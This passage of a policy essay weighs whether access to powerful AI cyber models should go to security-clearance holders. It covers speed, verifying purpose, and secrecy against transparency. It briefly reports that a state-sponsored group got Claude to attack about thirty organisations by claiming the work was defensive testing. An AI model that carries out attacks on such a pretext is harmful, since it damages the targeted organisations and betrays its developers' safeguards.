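Civilian access could start with people who already hold clearances. The best argument for this is speed, since the government has already investigated them and could confirm their status quickly. They also have a lot to lose if they misuse the models.

A cleared engineer at a power company could also receive secret warnings about which flaws a foreign government is exploiting, then use the model to look for those flaws first. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that developers design their programmes without seeing this intelligence. Identity checks could not replace the clearance in this case, because the engineer would need it to receive the warnings.

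The same argument counts against requiring new applicants to get clearances. Investigations for the tier that includes Secret averaged 57 days this spring, which would use up between a quarter and two-thirds of a head start of three to seven months. Most hospital engineers couldn't apply without a federal sponsor, and most foreign defenders couldn't apply at all. These are often the people with the least protection. Ee and Kraprayoon single out hospitals, utilities and port authorities as organisations that hold sensitive systems and chronically underspend on security.

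Existing clearance holders are also a poor match for the task. Several million people hold clearances, many of whom have never tested a computer system, and most of the volunteers who maintain open-source software don't have one. A record of loyalty and reliability doesn't show that someone has a technical reason to ask for an exploit, or could tell whether the answer was safe to run.

Defenders of the idea could reply that purpose is hard to verify by any method. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude to attack about thirty organisations in 2025, partly by telling it the work was defensive testing. A foreign spy can also earn a testing certificate and work for a properly registered firm. Clearance investigators at least look into foreign influence, which a company's identity check barely covers.

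That reply justifies accepting a clearance as evidence, but not requiring one. An active clearance could satisfy Anthropic's loosely defined requirement for background checks at its higher levels, but the applicant would still have to show relevant work and the system owner's permission. The employer's security officer could confirm the clearance, so that the developer never had to keep a list of cleared people with access to powerful hacking tools, a list that foreign intelligence services would very much want.

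Another objection is that secrecy keeps outsiders from learning when models fail. If a model on a Secret network gives an officer bad advice, a hospital using a similar model may never hear of it. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support restricted access as a temporary measure, concede that it makes developers' claims harder to verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the public shouldn't have to accept consequential AI outputs based on faith in institutions.

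Some secrecy is necessary. Nobody should publish the details of a flaw in hospital software before the hospital has fixed it. The government can still release useful figures about secret work. For example, it has disclosed how many FBI searches for Americans broke the rules without disclosing whom the FBI searched for. But Congress required the audits behind those figures, and no similar requirement seems to exist for AI models on classified networks.

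The objection applies to the classified network, not to the user's clearance. A cleared engineer who tested unclassified software on a commercial service would create no new secrets, and the model's developer could report on that use as openly as on anyone else's. It could publish how many people it had rejected or expelled, how often it blocked legitimate work and how long repairs took. Independent evaluators would also need access to the less restricted versions to check the developer's figures against their own. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats these evaluators as a separate group from governments and defenders, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would require access for them at every level above the teaching models.
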